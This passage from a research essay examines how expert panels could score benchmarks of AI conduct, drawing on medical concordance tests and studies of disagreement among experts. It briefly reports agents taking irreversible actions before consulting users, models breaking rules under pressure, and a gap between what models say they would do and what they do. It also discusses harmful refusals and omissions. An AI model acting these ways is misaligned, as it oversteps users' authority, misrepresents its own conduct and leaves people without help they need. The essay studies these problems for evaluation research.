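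These results come from early 2025 models, and newer ones can do much better on some surveys. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models including versions of Claude Haiku and Sonnet forecast answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match, stated forecasts scored between 0.011 and 0.023, and single answers between 0.056 and 0.090. On the World Values Survey, stated forecasts scored about 0.04, and single answers between 0.23 and 0.38.

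Both surveys are famous, so the models' training data may include their results. The preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a harder test, making forecasts for 22 questions before anyone had collected the answers. The model without extra training ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a rank correlation of 0.71) but much less well by how divided people were (0.31). Its answers were also too uniform. For example, it predicted that 85% of people would say they walked "a few times a week", when the real figure was 30%. A statistical test distinguished the simulated answers from the real ones on 20 of the 22 questions.

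Training on earlier survey data raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 observed in people. Ni and colleagues found that small models trained on thousands of human labels often beat much larger ones that were only prompted. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to state label distributions on ambiguous items. So training seems able to correct the narrowness of the forecasts, at least where many people have already answered similar questions.

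Models may be better at predicting whether people will disagree than by how much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models differed from human coders mainly on texts the coders themselves disagreed about, and that models also disagreed with one another on those texts. An assistant could therefore flag a contested question for a person to decide, even if it can't tell a 60-40 split from an 80-20 one. Bigger models aren't reliably better on contested questions. In *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), they did best where annotators agreed but often did worse than medium-sized models where annotators disagreed.

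Nearly all of this evidence concerns the public or paid annotators. Expert panels are smaller and publish their votes less often, and the study of six security experts described earlier found only a weak match. Good forecasts of a national poll are therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast the votes of a panel of neurologists.

### Should a model copy the spread?

Some researchers want the answers models give, as well as the predictions they make, to match human distributions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can represent people with different values. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model adopts a given perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does.

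The case for predicting the spread of opinion is that ordinary training treats disagreement between people as noise around an average preference, although much of it reflects real differences in values. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, its faults affect the same people everywhere. Suppose 58% of specialists would remove a clot from a certain kind of stroke patient, and every hospital starts following one model's advice. If the model always gives the majority answer, the treatment rate for these patients rises from 58% to 100% without any new evidence that the majority is right.

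This is a good reason to worry about a model that always gives the most common expert answer, but a much weaker reason to have it answer at random in proportion to expert opinion. Two identical patients could then get different advice for no explicable reason, and neither would know that the specialists were split. Telling both doctors about the split would preserve the disagreement and leave the choice to someone who can ask the patient. That is closer to Overton pluralism, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes as compatible with current training because long answers often include several perspectives.

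The main objection to matching a model to a population's answers is that the model will copy the population's errors too. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a matched model will give harmful answers as often as people do, and suggest limiting it to a range of reasonable answers. They add that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. In the physiotherapy panel described earlier, about 5% of the answers clearly or probably contradicted the expert's own written reasons. A model matched perfectly to that panel would make these errors at the same rate, and its score would not show them.

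Limiting the model to reasonable answers helps only if somebody can say which answers are reasonable, and experts may disagree about that too on a contested item. The objection is weaker against forecasts. A model can predict that one panellist in ten will misread a question without misreading it itself, and correctly forecasting that 10% of panellists will support a harmful action is no reason to take that action one time in ten.

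Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose distribution the model should match, a difficulty that remains when the model forecasts expert opinion. For the stroke patients, the specialists who treat them are an obvious choice, but there is no comparable profession to consult when an assistant has to decide whether to report its user.

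## Do experts disagree about AI conduct in the way physicians do?

Medical schools already score answers to questions about conduct by comparing them with a panel's answers. In the judgment concordance test (JCT), the examinee rates a professional's behaviour on a four-point scale with no midpoint. Deschênes and colleagues trace the format to a 2015 pilot study by Foucault and colleagues.

The pilot had 54 questions on 20 cases. Its panel consisted of attending physicians whom the students had nominated as role models of professionalism. Seventy-nine students then took the test and averaged 64.6 (SD 5.1), with an alpha of 0.64. A standard formula turns these figures into the typical error in one student's score:

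typical error = SD × √(1 - alpha) = 5.1 × √0.36 ≈ 3.1

A student's score could easily be six points too high or too low, and the whole class scored between 54 and 77. So the test could separate the best students from the worst but could not reliably rank most of the others. The true error is probably larger, because alpha does not account for the choice of panel.

Leaving out the midpoint stops examinees from earning marks by staying neutral, but it also hides doubt. Ten panellists who are all unsure whether a behaviour is relevant still have to choose one or the other. If five choose "relevant" and five "not very relevant", the key records a disagreement even though the panellists share the same doubt.

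The ethics script concordance test, which Tsai, Chen and Lei described in 2012, also records the examinee's first decision. In a later guide to writing such tests, Tsai (2017) explains that the examinee reads about a dilemma, agrees or disagrees with a proposed decision, and then says how new information shifts that decision. This improves on the ordinary format, which can't show when experts agree about the effect of a new fact but disagree about whether to act, as Lineberry and colleagues' gastroenterologists often did.

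Tsai also advises writers to use "true" dilemmas. This makes sense for ethics, but true dilemmas are likely to divide the panel, and the usual advice is to discard questions that do. An ethics test therefore depends more than a clinical test on a scoring method that can handle disagreement.

### Do these tests measure ethical judgment?

There is little evidence on this question. Thangarajoo, Nalliah and colleagues (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Script Concordance Test*, based 12 vignettes on a UNESCO casebook about human dignity and human rights, and used 18 clinicians' answers as the key. Alpha across the vignettes was 0.797. Each vignette separated students who did well on the whole test from those who did badly, and the researchers concluded that the test could distinguish students by their ethical reasoning ability. But this result shows only that the vignettes ranked students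 in similar ways.

First-year and final-year students did not score significantly differently. The most common evidence for clinical versions of the test is that scores rise with training, and this version lacks that evidence. Perhaps medical school doesn't improve ethical reasoning, in which case a good test would show no rise either. But then the test's defenders need other evidence that a high score means good judgment, such as how students behave with patients.

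It is also unclear how much moral judgment depends on reasoning. The Jubilee Centre's *Designing the Moral Dilemma Tests* (2023) describes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that intuition comes first and reasoning second. If Haidt is right, a panellist may choose a number first and then write reasons to justify it. Those reasons would still help an examiner spot a misreading, but they would be weaker evidence of why two panellists disagree.

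Some educators now use the format mainly for teaching, which requires less evidence that the scores are valid. The guide *Learning by concordance (LbC) to develop professional reasoning skills* describes online modules that show learners how each panellist answered and why. *Concordance of judgement* (2024) reports a similar exercise on professionalism in dental education, with 12 vignettes.

### How much do experts disagree?

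Three recent studies measured expert agreement on questions closer to AI conduct. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to five physicians and three language models. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate 18 Japanese-language counselling sessions in which AI models played both counsellor and client. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals. The table also includes the physicians who graded chatbot replies for HealthBench, described earlier.

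| Who judged | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five physicians (Mugu and colleagues) | Whether to take an action in 44 autonomy cases | Kappa 0.77 |
| Physicians, mostly in pairs (HealthBench) | Whether a chatbot's reply met a stated criterion | No split in 77.5% of cases |
| 15 counselling experts (Kiuchi and colleagues) | Quality of an AI counsellor's work | Intraclass correlation 0.20 to 0.26 on four scales, 0.03 on the fifth |
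| Ten AI safety researchers (Baig and colleagues) | Which of two research proposals is better | 53% at first, 77% on selected pairs |

These figures use different measures. Kappa corrects for chance, and the corresponding formula for a pair of judges is

kappa = (agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If "yes" and "no" are about equally common, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.77 means that two physicians agree on about 88% of cases. By the same calculation, the safety researchers' 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54, and their initial 53% corresponds to 0.06, barely better than chance.

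We can't conclude that physicians share values and AI researchers don't. Many of the autonomy cases involve an established rule. In one, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to hospital, and the question is whether the surgeon can perform a non-emergency operation. Gemini 1.5 answered yes because surgery was in the child's interest. When the researchers had ChatGPT reword the question to ask whether the surgeon had the necessary consent and authority, Gemini answered no because the girl's guardians had to consent. The first answer may have come from misunderstanding the question rather than from different values.

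With the original prompts, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5) matched the physicians' majority answer on only 22 to 27 of the 44 cases, although they agreed with one another almost as closely as the physicians did (kappa 0.73). Mugu and colleagues then adjusted the prompts until they could get no further improvement on those same cases, and the models matched on 38 to 40. Because of this tuning, the later figures probably overstate how well the models would do on new cases. The models were already old when the study appeared.

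Kiuchi and colleagues tested four newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. All four rated the AI counsellors' work higher than the experts did. The experts' average for overall quality was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the models' averages were 1.2 to 1.9 points higher. The experts criticised shallow responses to emotion and too much direction, while the models often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning. So even 2026 models can consistently disagree with professionals about what good conduct is.

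The counselling experts also disagreed widely with one another. An intraclass correlation of 0.20 means that only about a fifth of the variation in single ratings came from differences between the sessions. The rest came from the raters, including how strict each one was. The lowest figure, 0.03, was for how well the counsellor responded when clients argued against changing. The simulated clients rarely did this, so there was little to rate. The researchers chose not to train the panel to use the scales in the same way, and training might have reduced the disagreement.

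Averaging helps a lot. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of an average of k ratings is

k × r / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

The typical session had nine ratings. For r between 0.20 and 0.26, the formula gives 0.69 to 0.76, so another panel of nine would probably rank the sessions in roughly the same order. But the average rating can be stable even when the experts disagree about individual sessions.

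### What divides AI safety researchers?

*TASTE* tests research judgment, which is different from deciding when an assistant should refuse or report. It is relevant because a developer might recruit the same kind of people for a panel on AI conduct, and because the researchers recorded why they disagreed.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals for safety research. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Agreement was 53% before discussion and, after discussion, 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence.

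Most of this increase seems to come from choosing which judgments to count. Across all levels of confidence, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. Agreement among strong-confidence judgments rose from 59% to 68%, but there were only 76 of them before discussion and 65 after, so the gain could easily be due to chance. Discussion may help people who end up confident, but this study is weak evidence for it.

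For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. That left 92 pairs and raised estimated human agreement to 77%. To estimate agreement, they compared scores that may come from two different people, one for each proposal. In their summary, they report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals.

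Recordings of the discussions show what the researchers had disagreed about.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations about what would work or how AI would behave | 23% |
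| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements, and clearer proposals or better information could have prevented many of them. The next two account for 44%, and those disagreements would remain on a contested item. Physicians disagree for the same kinds of reasons. The exact shares are uncertain because a language model classified the transcripts. The researchers' value differences also concerned research priorities, and a question about reporting a user would probably bring out deeper conflicts.

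The initial 53% doesn't prove that the researchers lack expertise. One model wrote all the proposals, and the developers filtered them for quality, so many pairs may have been nearly equal. Agreement was much higher when the scores were far apart, which suggests that the researchers share some standards but can't use them to separate proposals of similar quality. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* pointed out that, with about ten minutes per proposal, the researchers may also not have had time to reach a considered view.

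### What does a human score of 77% imply?

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. A score on 92 pairs typically varies by about five points by chance, so this is only narrowly better than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore does not guarantee good research judgment by the experts' standards.

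Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. Its overall score was 60%, so it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same prompt. That is far enough below chance to suggest that it consistently applied the wrong standard. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but models did so anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on the same-prompt pairs.

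The human figure of 77% is easily mistaken for a ceiling. It estimates how often one researcher's preference matches another's, and a model could do better by always choosing the proposal that most researchers prefer. If a share q of researchers prefer the more popular proposal in a pair, two random researchers agree with probability

q² + (1 - q)²

If q is the same for every pair, 77% agreement requires q to be about 0.87, and a model that always picked the popular proposal would match 87% of the labels. But researchers would also agree 77% of the time if they were unanimous on 54% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5). In that case, no model could match more than 77% of the labels except by luck.

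The best achievable score is therefore between 77% and 87%, assuming that the people who supplied the labels are typical of the group. A model that scored 95% would be suspect because it might have learned the habits of particular raters. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of earlier judgments, the models did often look for the techniques that particular researchers liked.

The comparison also favours the humans because, as a commenter on LessWrong noted, the researchers discussed their judgments with a partner and the models did not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion.

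### A question that splits the panel

Suppose an AI assistant checking a company's accounts finds signs of fraud. It is considering an internal report when it learns that the evidence points to the head of compliance. Ten invented panellists rate how this fact changes the case for reporting internally. Five answer -2 (much weaker), one answers +1 and four answer +2 (much stronger).

| | -2 | -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
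|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists (invented) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Aggregate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Single best answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance to mode | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Distance to mean | 0.525 | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.725 | 0.475 |

Aggregate scoring gives 1 and 0.8 to opposite answers, so a model loses little by choosing either. Scoring by distance to the mean is worse because it gives 0.975 to the midpoint, which nobody chose, even though both camps would presumably say that the fact matters a great deal.

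Single-best-answer scoring and distance to the mode at least give the top mark to an answer that someone on the panel chose, but they give no marks to +2, which four panellists chose. If one panellist moved from -2 to +2, those two answers would swap marks. Even if expert opinion were split exactly as this panel is, +2 would get more votes than -2 in about 30% of random panels of ten.

The panellists' reasons would be more useful than another formula. Those who answered -2 may have assumed the report would go to the head of compliance, who could then destroy the evidence. Those who answered +2 may have imagined a report to the board, which urgently needs to know if a senior officer is involved. Both views are sensible, and the two groups might agree completely if the examiner specified who would receive the report.

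Now suppose the examiner specifies the board and three panellists still answer -2. Two want the assistant to do more than report internally and go straight to a regulator. The third wants it to do less, telling only the employee who assigned the task and leaving the decision to her. Neither their scores nor the opening question in Tsai's format would separate them, because all three would disagree with an internal report. The examiner would have to ask what they want the assistant to do instead.

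### How good is the analogy with medicine?

Many decisions about AI conduct resemble ones that professionals already make. Auditors decide when suspicious accounts justify a report, and doctors decide when a danger to others justifies breaking confidentiality. Physicians also disagree with one another, as the 86 French specialists did when considering thrombectomy. If educators can use panels despite such disagreement, disagreement among AI experts is not enough reason to reject the method.

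A more serious difference is the source of the experts' judgment. Clinicians on a reference panel have had similar training and have usually treated many patients like the one in the question. Script theory gives weight to their answers for this reason. AI assistants that can investigate a company and contact its board are new, so nobody has seen many such cases through to the end. The researchers who labelled *TASTE* had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety.

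People with long experience of human whistleblowing could fill part of the gap, but their judgments may not transfer. Suppose 30% of an assistant's fraud alarms are false. A human auditor with the same error rate might wrongly accuse a few people over a career. If the assistant raised one alarm at each of 10,000 companies, about 3,000 of those alarms would be false. An auditor could reasonably favour a lower threshold for raising an alarm for a colleague than for the assistant, so the panel has to answer questions about the assistant specifically.

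Outcomes can settle some of the disagreement. An investigation may show whether the fraud was real, and a large enough set of cases could show how often reports to an implicated manager lead to lost evidence. Experts who turned out to be right about these questions would deserve more weight in the scoring key. But outcomes can't show how many false accusations are acceptable for each fraud the assistant catches. Medicine has similar questions, such as how much disability or suffering a treatment can justify. The analogy with medicine is closest on these questions, but they are also where medical panel scoring has the least support.

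The comparison therefore works fairly well for the factual parts of a decision but badly for conflicts of value, in medicine as well as AI. Questions about AI conduct probably involve more conflicts of value, although none of these studies measured the proportion.

### Who counts as an expert?

Existing studies choose their experts in very different ways. Foucault and colleagues used doctors whom students admired. Deschênes and colleagues recruited people whose peers recognised them as experts in bilingual care, from a list drawn up partly by a consortium that provides French-language health training. Mugu and colleagues used specialists in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology to judge ethics cases. Each choice is defensible for its purpose, but none is evidence that the people chosen have better moral judgment than others.

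The mix of experts on the panel can decide the result. Suppose 80% of auditors think that the head of compliance's involvement strengthens the case for an internal report and 20% think it weakens the case, while AI safety researchers split the opposite way. In a panel with seven auditors for every three researchers, the expected share for "stronger" is 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Reversing the proportions lowers it to 38%. Under aggregate scoring, the credit for "stronger" then falls from 1 to about 0.61, even though opinion within each group is unchanged.

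Who counts as an expert should depend on what the panel has to judge. An auditor is well placed to judge whether transactions look fraudulent. An AI researcher may know better how often an assistant misreads such evidence or accepts forged documents as real. Neither has special authority on how to weigh an employer's confidentiality against harm to its customers. Ethicists can clarify that choice and expose bad arguments, but the people who would bear the consequences also have a claim to be heard.

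Pooling all these votes into one key hides which question each person was qualified to answer. Keeping the groups' answers separate would be better. If auditors and researchers agree about the facts but customers and employers disagree about the acceptable risk, a developer learns much more from knowing that than from a combined split of 60 to 40.

### Should a developer's rule override the panel?

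AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave, and a panel may disagree with those rules. Suppose a developer forbids its assistant from contacting anyone outside the company without permission, but seven of ten panellists think the assistant should alert a regulator about the fraud. Under aggregate scoring, an assistant that obeys the rule could get less than half the credit of one that breaks it.

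There are good reasons to let the rule decide what the assistant does. The developer is responsible for the product and may know about errors the panel has never seen. Users also need to know in advance what an assistant will do with their information. An assistant that overrides its instructions whenever it predicts most experts would approve is hard to control, and it could be wrong about the experts. Similarly, a surgeon who disagrees with the law on consent still has to follow it.

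But a developer also has commercial interests, and it may prefer a rule that protects it from complaints to one that protects the public. Its authority over the product doesn't make its rules right. If those rules supplied the whole answer key, a high score would show only that the model followed them, and a model trained on bad rules could score 100%.

The best solution is to score compliance and judgment separately. Where a lawful rule clearly applies, the assistant should normally follow it, and the panel's votes should count as evidence about the rule. If seven of ten informed experts think the rule leads to the wrong result, the developer should have to explain why it keeps the rule, but the assistant should not earn marks for breaking it. An order to take part in serious wrongdoing is an exception, because the assistant can refuse it without taking any drastic action of its own.

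Most rules leave gaps, and the panel is more useful there. A ban on outside contact doesn't settle whether the assistant should tell the board, tell the employee who assigned the task or just stop work. The panellists need to see the rule before they answer. Otherwise some will assume the assistant is free to call a regulator and others will assume it isn't, and the key will record their disagreement about the assistant's instructions as one about AI ethics.

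## How could a panel-scored test of AI conduct be built and checked?

Anyone testing how AI assistants handle cases like the suspected fraud has to decide which cases to include. The simplest way to get a clean answer key is to keep only what experts agree on, as HealthBench, the medical benchmark described earlier, does in its Consensus subset. The subset contains 3,671 examples, according to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), and relies on 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on.

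Physicians still disagreed when they applied those criteria, and every split that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed was over one of them. Splits were most common on criteria about seeking context (30.0% of cases) and emergency referrals (25.8%). Physicians can agree that a chatbot should ask for missing context and still disagree about whether a particular reply asked for enough. A test of AI conduct would include many questions about when to ask and when to escalate, so agreeing on general criteria wouldn't end the disputes.

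*InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench with 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries, each with its own physician-written criteria. Specific criteria can cover details that 34 general ones miss, but they are expensive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer), reports that HealthBench took 262 physicians.

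The alternative is to keep the disputed items. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which an AI agent has to decide whether to take a proposed action, such as deleting a file. Three computer science students labelled the scenarios and were unanimous on 79, split two to one on 70 and had no majority on seven. Keeping only the unanimous scenarios would have removed almost half the set. Some of the splits may come from misreadings, and the students weren't experts, but many of the removed scenarios would have been those where an agent most needs judgment.

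An examiner can keep both agreed and contested items and report them separately, since agreed items show whether a model makes plain mistakes and contested ones show what it does when informed people disagree. Contested items take more work because the examiner has to collect the panelists' reasons and fix faulty wording before concluding that a disagreement is real.

### Which actions no vote can excuse

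Under aggregate scoring, a model that posted the company's accounts online would earn partial credit if three of ten panellists chose that action. The test therefore needs a limit on acceptable actions that doesn't depend on the panel's votes.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, show one way to set it. Their benchmark, NOHARM, uses 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, and three physicians independently rated each option. They used a nine-point scale that combined whether the benefit outweighs the harm with how severe the harm would be. They rated the harm of leaving out a good action as well as that of taking a bad one.

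An option counts as severely harmful only if all its raters say so, and otherwise drops to a milder category. Options of uncertain value have their own category, and a model that recommends them loses marks for restraint but not for safety. For options that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the physicians' ratings were within two points of one another 95.5% of the time. That figure excludes the uncertain options, on which physicians would probably disagree most.

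An option's popularity has no effect on these ratings, because the physicians judge each option by itself instead of choosing a favourite. But the people who rate harm should be a separate group from the panel that votes. Anyone who votes for an action presumably doesn't consider it severely harmful, so if the same people did both, a single vote for an action would be enough to prevent the unanimous harm rating that the rule requires.

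Unanimity also gets harder to reach as the group grows. If each rater has a 90% chance of calling a dangerous action severe, three raters will all do so 73% of the time, but 15 raters only 21% of the time. A rule that bars an action when at least seven of nine raters call it severe would bar this one about 95% of the time. The same rule would bar a truly disputed action, one that half of all potential raters consider severe, only 9% of the time.

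Rating omissions matters because refusing can look safe when it isn't. Omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors across the 31 models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2025. The researchers also scored an imaginary model that only offers reassurance, and they say it produced more potential harm than any real model. It did make severe errors in a larger share of cases, about 29% compared with at most 22% for the real models. But it made 29 severe errors in total, while the two worst models made about 40 each, so an examiner should report both measures.

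NOHARM's method is easier to apply to questions of fact than to questions of value. Its raters considered only medical harm to the patient, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise. An AI assistant that suspects fraud could harm an innocent manager by reporting it or customers by staying silent. Raters should score those harms separately, because a combined score would hide a value judgment about how to weigh them.

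### What the model may answer

An assistant in doubt can often do better than guess. Pochampally's scenarios allow four responses: act now, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. For example, an assistant would request a fact by asking which of two files with the same name the user means. It may need to ask for permission before permanently deleting a file, even when it knows every fact.

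Missing information doesn't always prevent a decision. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical scoring systems such as CHADS2, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. A previous stroke counts for two points, four other risk factors count for one each, and a total of two or more means high risk. A patient who has had a stroke is therefore at high risk whatever their blood pressure. If a patient is known only to have diabetes, the total could fall on either side of the threshold.

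The models often reached a conclusion when a case lacked a fact needed to decide it. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only 11% of these cases as undecidable. When models reasoned step by step, 102 of their 125 errors came from filling in a plausible value for the missing fact. Telling models to be cautious didn't reliably fix this. With a cautious prompt, Llama 4 Maverick rose from 73% to 86% correct on undecidable cases but fell from 81% to 62% on cases where it had enough information.

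An examiner can use similar logic to distinguish missing information from real disagreement among experts. The panel answers the question several times, each time with a different value for the missing fact. If the panel's answer changes with the fact, the assistant should request it. If the panel splits the same way every time, more facts won't help, and the assistant may need to hand the decision to someone with the authority to make it. In the fraud case, the recipient of the internal report is a missing fact, but the panel could still disagree about going to a regulator once that fact is known.

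The timing of a question matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that cancel a flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists and only then tell the user. An agent shouldn't get credit for raising a concern after an irreversible step. Liu and colleagues check the record of the agent's actions as well as its final message.

The test's builders also have to supply replies to the model's questions. When Pochampally replied to agents with a fixed approval, 97.5% of the simple permission questions led to the proposed action, but only 33.3% of the questions about timing did. An agent that asks whether to act today or tomorrow can't tell which from a plain "yes". Writing suitable replies adds to the work of building the test, as does making sure that each response the model can choose is sometimes the right one. The students' majority label was "refuse"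 on only one of Pochampally's scenarios, which is far too few to compare models on refusal.

### Whether to mark the reasons

*MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas and weighted each criterion from -3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A response might earn marks for identifying who would be hurt or explaining how two duties were weighed against each other.

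To check whether the criteria favoured one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. This is encouraging but weak evidence of neutrality, because the researchers assigned the first group's conclusions at random. Even if every rubric strongly favoured its author's preferred conclusion, each set would contain about as many favoured arguments as disfavoured ones, and the averages would still match. Comparing the two arguments within each dilemma would reveal such a bias.

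The wording of the criteria can also change the score a lot. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44% of the human criteria broke MoReBench's rule about generality. Rewriting them raised models' scores by 18.4 points on average. When models wrote rubrics themselves, the leading models' rubrics captured 84% to 89% of the content of the human ones. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that models reason about morality better than MoReBench suggested.

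The capture figures alone are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored 18 points lower than Gemini's. Listing considerations seems much easier than using them well. Models could still help experts draft criteria, but *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* warns that a model gives inflated marks when it scores answers with a rubric it wrote.

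Breaking a judgment into small yes-or-no criteria makes marking more consistent. In *RubricsTree* (2026), an automated grader's scores for health advice agreed much better with six experts' scores when it used such criteria than when it gave one overall mark (an intraclass correlation of 0.876, up from 0.291). The experts had not curated the criteria, so this is better evidence than agreement within one team.

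However, clear criteria can't remove a disagreement about standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), experts rated how well AI responses maintained appropriate boundaries. Of the 170 responses that one expert rated 4, another rated 163 as 2. The second expert rated consistently across the study, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Averaging the two ratings would give a 3, which neither expert thought was right.

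Automated graders are good enough for much of the routine marking. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that cancer specialists agreed with one another on 84.0% of ratings and with an AI grader on 80.1%. Both figures fell to about 69% on criteria about the patient's current state and whether there was enough evidence for a decision. A conduct test would depend most on those criteria, so experts should mark at least a sample of them.

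A long answer can also meet more criteria just by mentioning more things. MoReBench has a length-corrected score, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its answers in characters. A model that averages 60 with 2,000-character answers drops to 30, while one that averages 40 with 500-character answers rises to 80, which seems to overcorrect. Setting the same length limit for every model would be simpler.

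Experts should answer the questions under the same conditions as the models before anyone decides what a good score is. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 criteria. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases and met 10.2 criteria on average. Without that comparison, a model that meets 15 of the 30 might look mediocre.

Even with a perfect rubric, raters can score only what the model writes. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, point out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. They propose a separate flag for errors that endanger patients, so that good prose elsewhere can't offset them. They haven't yet tested whether raters would apply the rubric consistently.

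### Checks before anyone trusts the score

The easiest check is to find out what a model can score without exercising judgment. On Pochampally's benchmark, always acting matches the students' majority label 46.3% of the time, and always asking for permission matches it 47.7%. The weakest of the ten models did only slightly better than these fixed answers, at 50.6%.

After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally also wrote a rule that checks only for certain words and phrases. Its answer is to request information if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing facts, to ask for permission if it contains one of 14 risk words, and to act otherwise. The rule matched the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did.

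Matched pairs of scenarios can reveal reliance on keywords. Pochampally's benchmark has 48 pairs meant to differ in one feature, such as whether the user can undo a deletion. The keyword rule's decision changed in only nine pairs, while the models' responses shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them. Good pairs are hard to write, though. In 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility, something else changed too.

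Liu and colleagues build pairs into the score. An agent gets credit only if it acts in the version where it should and holds back in the other. Always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability

p × (1 - p)

which is never more than 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. This works well when the panel agrees on both versions. On contested pairs, an examiner can instead compare how far the model and the panel move. When the user hadn't requested the proposed action, Pochampally's models became 78 to 100 points less likely to act, but the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%. The models were treating as a firm rule something the students regarded as a judgment call.

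Scoring the same answers against a second, independent panel shows how much a score depends on who wrote the key. In Pochampally's study, changing which student served as the reference moved Claude Sonnet 5's agreement by up to 25.3 points, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Zhang and colleagues found that models' scores were similar on patients from two cancer centres. This suggests that the scores don't depend heavily on the choice of patients, but it doesn't test the effect of changing the panel.

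Rewording the questions is just as important. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of choosing to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent ways of asking about the same action, though Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. All 30 models that Zhang and colleagues tested made worse decisions when the request was broad. Each question also needs more than one run, because a model's answers can vary. Pochampally got the same answer all five times in 53% to 94% of scenarios, depending on the model.

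The most important check is whether a model's behaviour matches its description of what it would do. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools and counted how often the agents asked the user. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models which action was right for a person in a difficult situation, then put the same models in that person's place. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared agents' commitment to a rule with their compliance under pressure. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their habits with their behaviour on everyday tasks.

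| Study | What the models said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Pochampally (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | Chose to ask the user in 47.5% of judgments | Asked in 4.2% of tasks |
| Reblitz-Richardson (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct) | Judged an action wrong | Took it anyway in about one in five screened scenarios |
| *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (three models) | Committed strongly to a rule in every run | Broke it under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs |
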